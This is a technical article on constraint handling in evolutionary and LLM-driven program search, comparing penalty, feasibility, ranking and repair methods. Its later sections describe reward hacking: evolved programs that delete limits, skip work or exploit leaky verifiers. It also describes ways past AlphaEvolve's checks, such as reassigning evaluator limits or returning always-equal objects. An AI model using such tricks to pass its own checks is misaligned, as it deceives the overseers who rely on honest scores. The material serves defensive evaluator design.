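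Outright rejection discards more mutations as candidates get closer to a limit. About half of all small random changes to a bracket at its mass limit add weight and make it invalid. If a design is at five separate limits and a mutation affects all of them independently, only about one mutation in 32 stays within every limit. The search can still improve, but it wastes most of its attempts.

#### Valid regions with a gap between them

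Like a very high penalty, rejection can stop a search from crossing between separate valid regions. Suppose a design has one number, x, and is valid when x is between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4. The best design is in the upper range, the search starts in the lower one, and a mutation changes x by at most 0.5. Getting from 1 to 3 takes at least four mutations, passing through invalid designs at 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Rejection removes the first of these, so the search never reaches the upper range, however long it runs.

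Occasional large mutations make the crossing possible but rare. If changes to x follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a design at x = 1 reaches x = 3 or beyond about once in 32,000 mutations. A mild penalty could let the intermediate designs survive long enough to have descendants on the other side.

Language models can cross some of these gaps in one step by rewriting a large part of a program. Designers can also start the search from several different programs, so that it doesn't have to cross a gap that has starting programs on both sides. Cheng and colleagues tested different starting programs on the table-reordering task with OpenEvolve, which divides its programs into separate groups called islands. When every island started from the same program, scores stopped at 0.74. With structurally different starting programs, one island reached 0.7755. They did not examine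 whether invalid programs lay between the starting points.

#### Gates on noisy measurements

A gate can also reject good candidates when its measurement varies from run to run. GEPA, another system that Cheng and colleagues tested, fully evaluates a new program only if it first outperforms its parent on a small sample of tests. This gate measures quality rather than validity, but noise affects both kinds of gate in the same way.

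On the data-centre task, data transfers started at slightly different random times in each simulation, so the same program could receive different scores. GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of its new programs. With GPT-5, all three GEPA runs ended at 68.97, the same score as the human-designed algorithm, while OpenEvolve averaged 92.2. The two systems differ in other ways, but Cheng and colleagues identify noisy comparisons as a cause of wrongful rejections. They recommend evaluating each candidate several times and using the median score.

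### Failed programs in program evolution

Designers of program evolution systems disagree about whether a failed program should remain available as a parent. According to Cheng and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve breeds only from correct programs, while OpenEvolve has no such restriction.

Their results do not show a clear advantage for either approach. OpenEvolve had a higher average score than ShinkaEvolve in 12 of the 20 combinations of task and language model, and a lower one in the other eight. Each average comes from only three runs, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The two systems also choose parents and write prompts differently. ShinkaEvolve's results therefore show that a search can be competitive while breeding only from correct programs, but they don't measure how much this restriction hurts the search.

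A correctness gate still allows programs that perform badly. On the load-balancing task, ShinkaEvolve tried assigning experts to GPUs in a zigzag pattern. This brought no gain at first and sometimes made the balance worse. The big improvement came when later programs used the pattern at several stages of the calculation. A gate that required immediate improvement might have removed the idea before then.

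#### Low scores and repairs

Cheng and colleagues advise giving invalid programs reduced scores instead of zero, because a failed program may contain ideas that later programs can use. To test the value of failed programs, they added automatic retries to OpenEvolve. On the transaction-scheduling task, repairing a program with a Python syntax error raised the final score by a factor of 1.1. On the table-reordering task, a program that had timed out at 600 seconds finished in 2.6 seconds after a retry and was the best of its run.

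These results support repairing failed programs, but they provide little evidence about what score an unrepaired program should get. Cheng and colleagues did not compare giving failed programs a reduced score with giving them zero. The repaired programs ran successfully before they improved the results, so a search that discards failed programs could have benefited equally by trying to repair them first. Cheng and colleagues also describe only two successful repairs, and they don't report how many repairs failed or how much extra computation the retries used.

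An evaluator can give partial credit for the tests a program passes, but a program with a syntax error doesn't run. The search still needs to preserve that program's text and error message. The system can put both in the language model's next prompt without making the failed program eligible to win. Classical evolutionary algorithms have no equivalent of the prompt, so an invalid candidate can influence later ones only if the algorithm repairs it or uses it as a parent.

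#### A search that never passed its gate

In CacheCraft, rejecting candidates early may have left the search with almost nothing to build on. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt, which can take up a lot of memory. CacheCraft evolves the rule that decides which results to discard. It first tests each new rule on 2% of RULER, a benchmark of tasks on long texts. It rejects rules that score below 45 points and runs a larger test on the rest before adding them to the database.

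In one experiment, Poudel and colleagues started from a rule that was structurally very different from the ones that scored well. After 500 iterations, no new rule had reached 45 points. The best had scored 6.2, which was too low to enter the database, so the search could not build on it. The 500 iterations were probably closer to 500 separate attempts from one starting point than to evolution.

Poudel and colleagues blame the variations instead, and conclude that small code changes do not turn a rule into one with a very different structure. Another of their runs partly supports this. It started from a different distant rule and reached 73.4 points after 500 iterations, so the gate had not stopped it. But it never used any of the three signals in their best rule, which scored about 91.

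They report no comparison run without the gate, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The starting rule may also have been flawed. It used the scoring idea of an existing method, ExpectedAttention, whose official version scored 68.5 on RULER when it discarded 80% of the stored results and 42.3 when it discarded 88%. Their other searches from distant rules discarded 83%. If this search did too, a faithful copy of ExpectedAttention should have passed the gate or come close.

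The result is therefore weak evidence about gates in general, and it concerns a quality threshold. A rule that scores 6.2 can be valid, meaning it returns the right number of positions, and still choose them poorly. A correctness gate would have kept such a rule as a possible parent.

The threshold saved computing time. The first test took 60 to 90 seconds and the larger test 300 to 450, and only about 12% of new programs in the largest run reached the database. Poudel and colleagues estimate an eightfold saving over giving every program the larger test, but that figure appears to leave out the time spent on the first test. With that time included, the average falls from about 375 seconds per program to about 120, closer to a threefold saving.

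A designer can keep much of this saving by running the starting program through every gate before the search begins. If the program fails a quality threshold, the designer can set the threshold just below the program's score and raise it as better programs appear. If the program fails a validity check, loosening the check would admit the candidates it is meant to exclude, so the designer needs a valid starting program or a method that can make progress from invalid ones.

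## Ranking valid candidates first while learning from invalid ones

A search can keep invalid candidates as parents without letting a high score make up for their violations. Most methods for doing this drop the penalty weight and instead change how the search compares candidates. An example with five candidates, unrelated to the brackets, shows how the methods differ.

| Candidate | Score | Violation | Penalised score, w = 10 |
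|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 130 | 1 | 120 |
| D | 150 | 5 | 100 |
| E | 60 | 0.2 | 58 |

The penalty ranks C first and ties D with the best valid candidate, even though D is 5 units over the limit. Rejecting every invalid candidate would keep only A and B and lose C, which may be one small change away from a valid design that beats A.

### Feasibility rules

Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed three rules for deciding a tournament between two candidates:

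- A valid candidate beats an invalid one.
- Between two valid candidates, the higher score wins.
- Between two invalid candidates, the smaller violation wins.

Since a valid candidate has a violation of zero, the rules fit into a few lines of code:

```
def better(x, y):
    if v(x) == 0 and v(y) == 0:
        return s(x) > s(y)
    return v(x) < v(y)
```

The order is A, B, E, C, D. The rules need no penalty weight because no comparison uses both the score and the violation. The evaluator can also skip scoring invalid candidates, as it can with outright rejection.

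For algorithms that need a single number for each candidate, Deb gives an equivalent formula. A valid candidate keeps its own score, and an invalid one gets the worst valid score in the population minus its violation. The worst valid score here is 90, so E gets 89.8, C gets 89 and D gets 85.

An earlier method by Powell and Skolnick shows the problem with using the score to compare invalid candidates. It subtracts an ordinary penalty, then lowers all the invalid candidates by the same amount until the best of them scores the same as the worst valid one. With a penalty weight of 10, C drops from 120 to 90, D to 70 and E to 28. A still comes first, but the invalid candidates now rank C, D, E instead of E, C, D. In a population with no valid candidates, selection depends entirely on that order, which can lead the search away from the valid region.

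Deb compared the two methods on a problem whose valid region is a narrow crescent covering about 0.7% of the search space. With a penalty weight of 1, Powell and Skolnick's method found no valid solution in 11 of 50 runs. The feasibility rules found one in every run and came within 1% of the optimum in 58% of them.

With several constraints, the designer still has to normalise the violations before adding them. A poor choice of scale can change the order of the invalid candidates but can't rank any of them above a valid one.

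#### Convergence on the first valid candidate

The main weakness of the rules is that the first valid candidate beats everything else in the population. Its copies can take over before the search finds a better valid region.

Deb observed this effect with large penalties on a welded-beam design problem, which has four variables and five constraints. He ran a genetic algorithm 50 times at each penalty weight, with about 40,000 evaluations per run. Thirteen runs found no valid design when the weight was 1. With much larger weights, every run found one, but the best design usually cost over 50% more than the true optimum. The feasibility rules give the first valid candidate the same advantage as a very large penalty does.

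Deb's remedy is niching, which limits competition to similar candidates. When two valid candidates meet in a tournament, the algorithm compares their scores only if they are close together. Otherwise it looks for another opponent for the first candidate, which wins by default if the algorithm checks a quarter of the population without finding a close one. An unusual valid candidate can therefore survive with a mediocre score. Rahimi and colleagues also say that the main criticism of Deb's method is the difficulty of maintaining diversity, and that it sometimes needs niching together with unusually high mutation rates.

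How well Deb's rules work also depends on how the search stores and generates candidates. On a problem with 38 constraints, 9 of 50 runs using the rules found no valid solution when the algorithm stored each design as a string of bits. When it stored the variables as ordinary numbers and used niching and mutation, all 50 runs beat the best previously published solution.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*, criticise the rules because a slightly invalid candidate with an excellent score loses to any valid candidate, however poor. In the example, a search with room for three candidates would keep A, B and E. It would drop C, whose score is more than twice E's, because C is 0.8 units further over the limit.

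### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao give candidates like C a chance by sometimes ignoring the violation. Their procedure is a version of bubble sort, with one parameter, a probability P:

1. Put the population in random order.
2. Go down the list, comparing each candidate with the one below it. If both are valid, compare their scores. If not, compare their scores with probability P and their violations otherwise. Swap the two if the lower one wins.
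3. Repeat the sweep as many times as there are candidates, stopping early if a sweep changes nothing.

The candidates at the top become parents. If P is 0, the order is the same as under the feasibility rules. If P is 1, only the score counts, and the order is D, C, A, B, E. Runarsson and Yao mostly used 0.45, keeping P below one half so that comparisons favour smaller violations overall.

Suppose a sweep starts with D, C, A, B, E. The first two comparisons happen to use the violation, so C and then A move above D. The draw selects the score for the comparison between D and B, so D stays where it is. B beats E on both measures. The order after one sweep is C, A, D, B, E, and another sweep could easily change it.

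A always wins a comparison with B or E, but it loses a comparison with C or D with probability 0.45. C or D is first in 40% of random starting orders, and in about 30% of cases after five full sweeps. More sweeps strengthen the bias against invalid candidates.

The typical failure comes from setting P too high. Selection then favors invalid candidates with good scores, and the search may never find a valid solution. Even with a good value of P, unlucky draws can remove the best valid candidate from the population.

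### A tolerance that shrinks

The ε-constrained method treats small violations as zero for part of the run. Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, attribute the method to Takahama and colleagues. The comparison differs from the feasibility rules in one line:

```
def better(x, y, eps):
    if max(v(x), v(y)) <= eps or v(x) == v(y):
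        return s(x) > s(y)
    return v(x) < v(y)
```

With a tolerance ε of 1, every candidate except D counts as valid, so the order is C, A, B, E, D. When the tolerance drops below 1, C falls to fourth and A ranks first. Huang and colleagues note that a tolerance of zero gives the feasibility rules, while an infinite tolerance ranks candidates by score alone.

The designer usually lowers the tolerance to zero on a schedule such as

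ε(t) = ε₀(1 − t/T)^p

where t is the generation, ε₀ is the starting tolerance, T is the generation at which it reaches zero, and p controls how quickly it falls at first. With ε₀ = 5, T = 100 and p = 2, D leads at generation 0, C leads from generation 1 to 55, and A leads from generation 56.

This resembles a penalty weight that rises during the run, but it sets the permitted violation in the constraint's own units. At a tolerance of 1, D would lose to the other four whatever its score. Violations within the tolerance are not penalized, so C is ranked on its full 130 points.

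The method can fail if the schedule doesn't suit the problem. If the tolerance shrinks too quickly, the search behaves almost from the start as it would under feasibility rules. If it shrinks too slowly, the population may gather around candidates like C and have few generations left to find a good valid design. If the run ends before generation T, the top-ranked candidate may still be invalid.

### Repairing invalid candidates

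A repair operator changes an invalid candidate until it satisfies the constraint, and the evaluator then scores the changed version:

```
if v(x) > 0:
    x = repair(x)
if v(x) == 0:
    population.add(x, s(x))
```

For an overweight bracket, the operator could thin every plate by the same proportion until the mass reaches 10 kg. In the earlier example, trimming the 12 kg bracket reduced the load it can hold from 52 to 41 kilonewtons, which is still more than the 40 that the 9.5 kg bracket holds.

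The ranking of the five candidates depends on how many points the repairs remove. If C loses 25 points, D loses 70 and E loses 2, their repaired scores are 105, 80 and 58. The order is then C, A, B, D, E, and all five are now valid.

The designer can put the repaired version in the population, or keep the original and give it the repaired version's score. Keeping the original preserves more variety, but the search must then save the repaired version as its result.

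Repair works best when the designer knows how to correct a violation with little computation. Reducing a bracket's mass is easy, but no general procedure can make a program pass a test it has failed. A repair can also steer the search towards one kind of solution. For example, an operator that always thins every plate in proportion will not produce a design that keeps one plate thick and removes another. Repairs also take computation. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues left repair methods out of their comparison because the extra evaluations would have given those methods an unfair advantage.

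Some related methods avoid making invalid candidates. Rahimi and colleagues describe special operators that turn valid parents into valid offspring, though these need a valid starting population. They also describe decoders, one of which maps every point of a cube to a point in the valid region. The search can then move freely inside the cube, but the mapping takes a lot of computation.

Runarsson and Yao used a simple operator of this sort for the upper and lower bounds on each variable. If a mutation went out of bounds, their program tried again up to ten times and left the variable unchanged if every retry failed.

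### Separate populations

Another approach, which Kimbrough and colleagues developed, stops valid and invalid candidates from competing for the same places:

1. Keep valid candidates in one population and invalid candidates in another.
2. Choose parents by score in the valid population and by violation in the invalid one.
3. Evaluate the offspring and move each one to the population that matches its validity.
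4. At the end, return the highest-scoring member of the valid population.

A ranks above B in the valid population, and the order in the invalid one is E, C, D. The feasibility rules give the same orders, but different candidates can survive. With room for only two candidates, the feasibility rules keep A and B. Two populations with one place each keep A and E, so the search always has a parent just outside the limit.

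The main parameters are the sizes of the two populations. A large invalid population uses evaluations that the valid one could have used, while a small one may contribute little. Selection in the invalid population ignores the score, so it ranks E above C and may move the population toward a part of the boundary where every valid design is poor.

Rahimi and colleagues also list the segregated genetic algorithm, which selects one group with a small penalty and another with a large one. With a weight of 2, the five candidates rank D, C, A, B, E. With a weight of 50, they rank A, B, C, E, D. Taking the best from each list keeps D and A, so the search can approach the limit from both sides. The designer has to choose two penalty weights instead of one, which Rahimi and colleagues call the method's main difficulty. They also mention an algorithm that reserves part of a single population for invalid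 candidates.

### Violation as a second objective

The designer can also treat minimizing violation as a second objective alongside maximizing the score. Multi-objective algorithms compare candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

A dominates B because it has a higher score and the same violation. It also dominates E, since it is better on both measures. It does not dominate C, which has a higher score but a larger violation, and neither A nor C dominates D. A typical algorithm then sorts the population into layers:

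1. Find every candidate that no other candidate dominates. These form the first layer.
2. Remove them and repeat the process to find the next layer.
3. Choose parents from the earliest layers.

The first layer contains A, C and D, the next contains B, and the last contains E. The method uses no penalty weight, but it doesn't rank A, C and D against each other. Runarsson and Yao doubt that it makes the problem easier, because the search still has to balance the two objectives. The search can also spend much of its time on candidates like D, which score well but are far from valid.

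Some methods use dominance or separate objectives only to choose parents. In *Constraint-handling in genetic algorithms through the use of dominance-based tournament selection*, Coello Coello and Mezura Montes use dominance in each tournament and say that their algorithm needs neither a penalty function nor niching. Surry and Radcliffe's COMOGA treats score and violation as two objectives. Each time it selects a parent, it decides at random which objective to use, and it adjusts the probability during the run.

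### Keeping an invalid candidate out of the final result

Most of these methods can put an invalid candidate first at some point in the run.

| Method | Order | When an invalid candidate can come first |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 10 | C, then A and D tied, B, E | When its gain in score exceeds its penalty |
| Feasibility rules | A, B, E, C, D | When the population has no valid candidate |
| Stochastic ranking, P = 0.45 | Varies | In any generation, by chance |
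| Tolerance of 1 | C, A, B, E, D | While the tolerance is above zero |
| Repair | C, A, B, D, E after repair | When the search returns an unrepaired original |
| Separate populations | A, B in one; E, C, D in the other | Never in the valid population |
| Second objective | A, C and D tied, then B, E | Whenever the designer chooses from the first layer without checking violations |

A final gate solves this problem for all of them. The program keeps a record of the best valid candidate, separate from the population:

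```
best = None
for x in every_candidate_evaluated:
    if v(x) == 0 and (best is None or s(x) > s(best)):
        best = x
```

The search can then use any ranking to choose parents, as long as it takes its final result from this record. In the example, C can rank first in the population and have descendants while A remains the recorded best. If one of those descendants is valid and scores 110, it replaces A in the record.

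The program should update its record of the best valid candidate after every evaluation, because the population may lose that candidate before the last generation. The validity check must use the real limit, not the search's temporary tolerance. If the record is still empty at the end, the program should report that it found no valid solution rather than return the candidate with the smallest violation, which is still invalid.

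Runarsson and Yao report that, for one standard benchmark problem, a solution published by Homaifar and colleagues was similar to their own but violated two constraints.

Even a small permanent tolerance, such as exact-value constraints need, can let a search score better than the true optimum. On a minimisation problem with such constraints, Runarsson and Yao's best run reached 5126.497, below the true optimum of 5126.498, which they attribute to the tolerance. The difference is negligible here, but a designer who allows a tolerance should expect the search to use all of it.

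### Benchmark comparisons

Runarsson and Yao tested stochastic ranking on 13 mathematical problems, running it 30 times on each. Each generation had 200 candidates, and the 30 highest-ranked became parents. A run lasted up to 1,750 generations, or 350,000 evaluations.

With P at 0.45, all 30 runs found the optimum on six of the problems. On all but one problem, the results were better than the latest published ones, which came from runs of 1.4 million evaluations. The two studies used different search algorithms, though, so the ranking may not explain the whole improvement.

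A second experiment isolates the effect of the ranking better, because Runarsson and Yao kept their search algorithm the same and replaced stochastic ranking with Joines and Houck's rising penalty. When the penalty's weight rose in proportion to the generation number, stochastic ranking had better best, median, mean and worst results on 10 of the 13 problems. When the weight rose with the square of the generation number, the penalty did better on only one problem.

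#### When the violation always decides

Setting P to 0, which gives the feasibility order, made results worse on six problems and left them about the same on the other seven. In one of the six, the valid region is many small, separate spheres, so the search can use invalid candidates to move from one sphere to another. With P at 0, no invalid candidate becomes a parent once a generation contains 30 valid ones, and the search then behaves much like outright rejection.

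The method can be sensitive to small changes in P. Raising P from 0.45 to 0.475 generally improved the best solutions, but on one problem only 6 of the 30 runs then found any valid solution. On another problem, lowering P from 0.45 to 0.425 increased the number of runs that reached the optimum from 20 to all 30.

These experiments are good evidence that keeping some invalid candidates can help and that always ranking valid ones first is often enough. They don't show that 0.45 is the right value for other searches. On the problem where most runs failed at 0.475, Runarsson and Yao also got much better results at 0.45 by changing only how quickly the mutation sizes adapt.

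#### Constraints that change over time

Ameca-Alducin and colleagues compared four methods on problems that change during the run. They used 14 test functions, with 30 runs for each, and a population of 20. The objective changed every 1,000 evaluations, and on some functions the constraints changed too.

The main measure was the average distance from the current optimum. Feasibility rules and the ε-constrained method did best overall, and the penalty did worst on most functions. On one function, the average error was 0.216 for feasibility rules, 0.223 for the ε-constrained method, 0.392 for stochastic ranking and 2.316 for the penalty. The penalty also found valid solutions less often. On another function, the other three methods found one in every period between changes, while the penalty did so in 72% of periods.

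Two choices in the experiment worked against the penalty. Whenever the best candidate was invalid, the error measure used the worst candidate in the population instead. The researchers also tested only one penalty weight, 2.5, so the results do not show how a well-tuned penalty would have performed. But the penalty got very close to the optimum about as often as feasibility rules and the ε-constrained method did.

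Ameca-Alducin and colleagues describe stochastic ranking as fast but unreliable. On one function, it took an average of 145 evaluations to get very close to the optimum, while feasibility rules took 340. But it got that close in only 17% of periods, compared with 26% for feasibility rules.

The averaging may exaggerate the penalty's speed. In one setting, the penalty succeeded in only about one period out of 300, and its published average is 31.47 evaluations. A single success after 944 evaluations, divided by all 30 runs, would give that average. If unsuccessful runs count as zero in this way, a method that fails more often will appear faster.

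The valid region also covered more than 40% of the search space in many of these problems. Even random sampling easily finds valid candidates in a region that large, so the comparison provides little evidence about problems like Deb's crescent, where fewer than one random candidate in a hundred is valid.

#### A newer method that weighs both measures

Huang and colleagues return to weighing score against violation. They sort differences in each into numbered intervals, then add the numbers. If C's 30-point advantage over A falls in interval 3 and its extra violation falls in interval 2, C wins. They argue that this method is more accurate than always putting the violation first, and report faster and more reliable convergence on two public test sets, CEC 2006 and CEC 2017.

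The people who proposed this new method ran the test themselves, so the result needs independent confirmation. The method can also rank an invalid candidate above a valid one, so designers who use it still need the final gate.

### What exact formulas leave untested

All these benchmarks define their constraints with exact formulas. A candidate is valid if the formulas give acceptable values, and no candidate can alter the formulas or crash the code that calculates them. The comparisons therefore measure how efficiently a search finds good valid solutions, not how well it performs when the validity check is flawed.

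Suppose a bug gives a sixth candidate, F, a score of 1,000, but the evaluator correctly records that F breaks the constraint by 10 units. Feasibility rules put F last. A penalty with a weight of 10 lowers its score to 900, which still puts it first, and stochastic ranking lets it win some comparisons.

But if the check records F's violation as zero, F comes first under every method in the table and passes the final gate.

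The benchmarks measure exactly how much each invalid candidate violates the constraints, but a check on a program often returns only pass or fail. Feasibility rules then rank all failed programs equally, so they can't guide the search until one passes. Counting the tests each program fails provides some guidance.

Program evolution also evaluates far fewer candidates. Runarsson and Yao's runs used up to 350,000 evaluations each, while AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples. A method that needs many generations to reach the valid region may run out of evaluations when evolving programs, even if it does well on the mathematical problems.

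## Writing a check that cannot be passed without doing the task

With a gate, a candidate can gain from breaking a requirement only if the check misses the violation. Searches have repeatedly produced candidates that break a requirement and still pass the check.

### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Charles Ofria, whose story is in Lehman and colleagues' collection, ran into this problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without their also evolving to replicate faster. The organisms could replicate faster by carrying out certain computing tasks, so he had the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system removed it.

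Replication rates stayed level at first, then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main environment. Rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing a test. Requiring it to pass ten tests would reduce that chance to about one in a thousand, but an organism that performed the tasks one time in ten would still pass all ten about 35% of the time.

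Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that was about to out-replicate its ancestors. This worked because he measured the organisms in the environment where they competed, so there was no separate test for them to respond to. Random mutation and selection produced both exploits without a language model.

### Repairs that passed their tests

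In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) measured how often a gate lets bad work through. They re-examined published repairs from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, on 105 bugs in C programs. All three systems accept a patch only if the program passes every test.

| System | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
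|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

The gate failed in two ways. For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, no patch gave the right output even on the tests. The scripts that ran the tests wrongly accepted these patches, in some cases because they checked only whether the program exited normally. For 16 of the remaining 18, the patches passed the tests but were still wrong because the tests covered too little.

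Most of the wrong patches amounted to deleting a feature. To test deletion alone, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 bugs and correctly repaired three, at least as many as any of the other systems.

None of these systems used a language model, and the bugs came from a single benchmark, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But Kali's results suggest a quick trial for any new check. Before the search starts, the designer can submit candidates that plainly don't do the job, such as one that returns nothing, one that returns its input unchanged and one that crashes. If any passes, the search will probably find it too.

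### Recomputing the result from the candidate's output

A candidate should output the object it constructs, and the evaluator should compute the score from that object. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes this arrangement for a geometry problem where the goal is a large radius. The evolved function outputs only the centres. The evaluator rejects malformed output, computes the radius from the centres and returns it as the score.

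Suppose the task is to fit equal circles into a square of side 1. For a given set of centres, the largest possible radius is half the shortest distance between any two centres or the shortest distance from a centre to a side, whichever is smaller. The check can calculate this radius from the coordinates, so candidates don't include a radius that could be overstated.

The same principle applies to limits. One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, called Prism, was to assign language models to GPUs as cheaply as possible without exceeding each GPU's memory. The limit was a variable in the file that the search could rewrite. One program deleted the variable, which should have caused an error as soon as the code referred to it. But the program also caught that error and carried on, with an effect like this:

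```
try:
    fits = memory_used <= MEMORY_LIMIT
except NameError:        # MEMORY_LIMIT no longer exists
    fits = True
```

Counting every crash as a failure would not have helped here, because the candidate handled the error itself and returned an ordinary-looking answer, so the error never reached the evaluator. A reliable check would add up the memory of the models on each GPU in the finished assignment and compare each total with its own copy of the limit, so that deleting the variable would not help the candidate pass.

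### Checking that all the work is there

In CacheCraft, the search for rules that decide which parts of a language model's stored data to keep, one exploit came from deleting a few characters. A rule ranks the positions in the text and should return only the best k of them. In simplified form, a mutation changed the first of these lines into the second:

```
keep = ranked[-k:]     # the k highest-ranked positions
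keep = ranked          # every position
```

A model that keeps all its data answers questions very well, so the rule received a high score for compressing nothing. Poudel and colleagues treated this as a condition missing from the evaluator, and strengthened what they call the output contract. For rules that select single positions, the contract amounts to this:

```
def valid(keep, length, budget):
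    return (len(keep) == budget
            and len(set(keep)) == budget
            and all(0 <= i < length for i in keep))
```

The first line of the test would have rejected the faulty rule.

The contract for rules that keep whole chunks of text is looser, because the number of positions has to be rounded to full chunks. It requires a rule to keep at least one position and the same number for every text in a batch, with all positions distinct and in range. A rule that kept every position could meet these conditions, so preventing that depends on the code that sets the number of chunks. An upper limit would be safer. With a budget of 696 positions and chunks of 20, for example, the evaluator could reject any rule that keeps more than 700 positions.

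Checking only the number of items in the output is often not enough. In Cheng and colleagues' table-reordering task, a program may change the order of the rows and fields but not their contents, and it scores well when neighbouring rows begin with the same text. A program that replaced a thousand different rows with a thousand copies of one row would score extremely well and still pass a check on the number of rows. The evaluator has to confirm that every row appears in the output exactly as often as in the input, with the same value in every field. GenProg's empty sorted list would have failed the same kind of comparison.

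### Limiting what the search may change

In Prism, the language model could rewrite a whole file. A program evolution system can instead ask for small edits, called diffs, inside a part of the program marked as the evolve block. Anything outside the block, such as a memory limit, then stays as the designer wrote it.

Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made reward hacking considerably more frequent and harder to spot than small edits did. They support this with two cases, Prism and the data-transfer program that left out some of the data, but give no counts for either method, so the size of the difference is unknown. It is plausible that full rewrites lead to more hacking, since they can make any change a small edit can and more.

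Small edits make it harder to reach a program with a very different structure. Cheng and colleagues still recommend starting with them and switching to full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before switching, they advise removing from the file any code that the search has no reason to change. In the data-transfer task, they found that the language model did best with little more than the signature of the route-finding function and a few helper classes. When they included the simulator's internals in the prompt, the model wasted iterations adjusting irrelevant details.

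Restricting edits doesn't protect against exploits inside the permitted area. CacheCraft allowed changes only to a small module with two functions, one to score positions and one to select them, and the missing slice was in the selection code. Likewise, changes to the placement algorithm alone could have produced the load balancer that gave 97% of the experts no weight.

#### Google Cloud's five checks

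Google Cloud lists five techniques against reward hacking in AlphaEvolve:

- Search the program's syntax tree, the structured form that a compiler builds from source code, for the names `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`, and return None if any appears.
- Verify that the code outside the evolve block is unchanged.
- Run the evolved function twice on the same input and require identical output.
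- Check the evaluation time, since a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer.
- Put the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see.

The first check forbids seven names, which blocks some obvious ways for a program to interfere with its evaluator. `os` gives access to files, `inspect` can reveal the source code of other functions, and `setattr` can replace a value in another part of the program. But the list covers only the methods that somebody thought of. In Python, a program that can import the evaluator can change its limit with an ordinary assignment such as `evaluator.LIMIT = 10**9`, which uses none of the seven names. A check on names could also miss `__import__("os")`, because "os" appears there only as text.

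The second check catches edits to the source file but not changes that the program makes while it runs. The assignment to `evaluator.LIMIT` could be inside the evolve block, and the text outside would still match the original.

Running the candidate in a separate process deals with both gaps more thoroughly. The process receives the test input, has no access to the evaluator's files or memory, and sends back plain data such as numbers and lists. Plain data matters because a Python program can return an object whose equality test always succeeds, so a check that compared it with the right answer would find them equal. The evaluator should also keep the correct answers out of the process so that the candidate can't read or delete them.

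The third check detects random behaviour only if it appears in exactly one of the two runs. The outputs differ in half of all pairs of runs for a program that cheats half the time, but in only about 2% of pairs for one that cheats once in a hundred runs. The check also rejects honest programs that use random numbers, as many good search methods do, unless the evaluator fixes the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random sequence.

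Evaluation time is better used as a warning than as a reason to reject a program. On the load-balancing task, the open-source starting program took 693 milliseconds and the best evolved program took 1.51, a genuine speed-up of more than 400 times. A rule that rejected any program hundreds of times faster than its ancestor would have discarded the main result. It could also miss a program that had memorised the answers and waited before returning them.

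Hiding the scoring file prevents the model from looking for loopholes in the code, but the loopholes remain. Selection based on scores alone can still favor candidates that exploit them, as it did with Ofria's organisms.

### Rounding errors and gaps between sample points

Mathematical problems have exact definitions, but computers usually check solutions with rounded numbers or at a limited set of points. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner report in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited this difference. They call a verifier "leaky" if it accepts solutions that the exact definition excludes.

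The project's first experiment was a search for a function that maximises a ratio of integrals. The evaluator estimated the integrals from the function's values at selected points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing very irregular functions for which these estimates were wrong, and which therefore received impossibly high scores.

They say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step widths. The area under such a function is exactly the sum of each step's height times its width. The other integral measures how much the function overlaps a shifted copy of itself. For equal steps, this overlap changes linearly between joints as the shift grows, so its lowest value must be at a joint or an end. Restricting candidates to this form therefore allows an exact check at a limited number of points.

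#### Conditions that must hold everywhere

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) passes all 101 tests, ignoring rounding error, because it is zero at each of those points, but it is negative everywhere between them.

Adding test points helps only until the search finds a function that dips below zero between them. The evaluator can rule this out by limiting the function's slope and requiring a safety margin at each test point. Let L be the steepest slope allowed and h the distance between neighboring test points. Every x is within h/2 of a test point, so the function can be at most Lh/2 lower there than at the nearest test point. If the evaluator requires a value of at least Lh/2 at each test point, the function cannot be negative anywhere.

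With h = 0.01 and L = 10, the margin is 0.05. The slope of the sine function above reaches about 314, so the slope limit excludes it. The method also rejects valid functions that are steeper than L or come closer to zero than the margin.

#### What a tolerance is worth

Evaluators often permit a small error so that they don't reject correct solutions because of rounding. The search can exploit this allowance to raise its score. Suppose the task is to pack 26 circles into a square, and the check lets each pair of circles overlap by up to ε and each circle stick out of the square by up to ε. Enlarging every radius in a valid packing by ε/2 produces a candidate that still passes. Its score, the sum of the radii, rises by 13ε, which is 0.000013 when ε is one millionth.

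A loose check could produce an apparent record on this problem. Ishibashi and colleagues' best valid result, 2.63599, exceeds the 2.635977 that an OpenEvolve user reported in 2025 by about as much as a loose tolerance could add. This doesn't show that either result relied on a tolerance.

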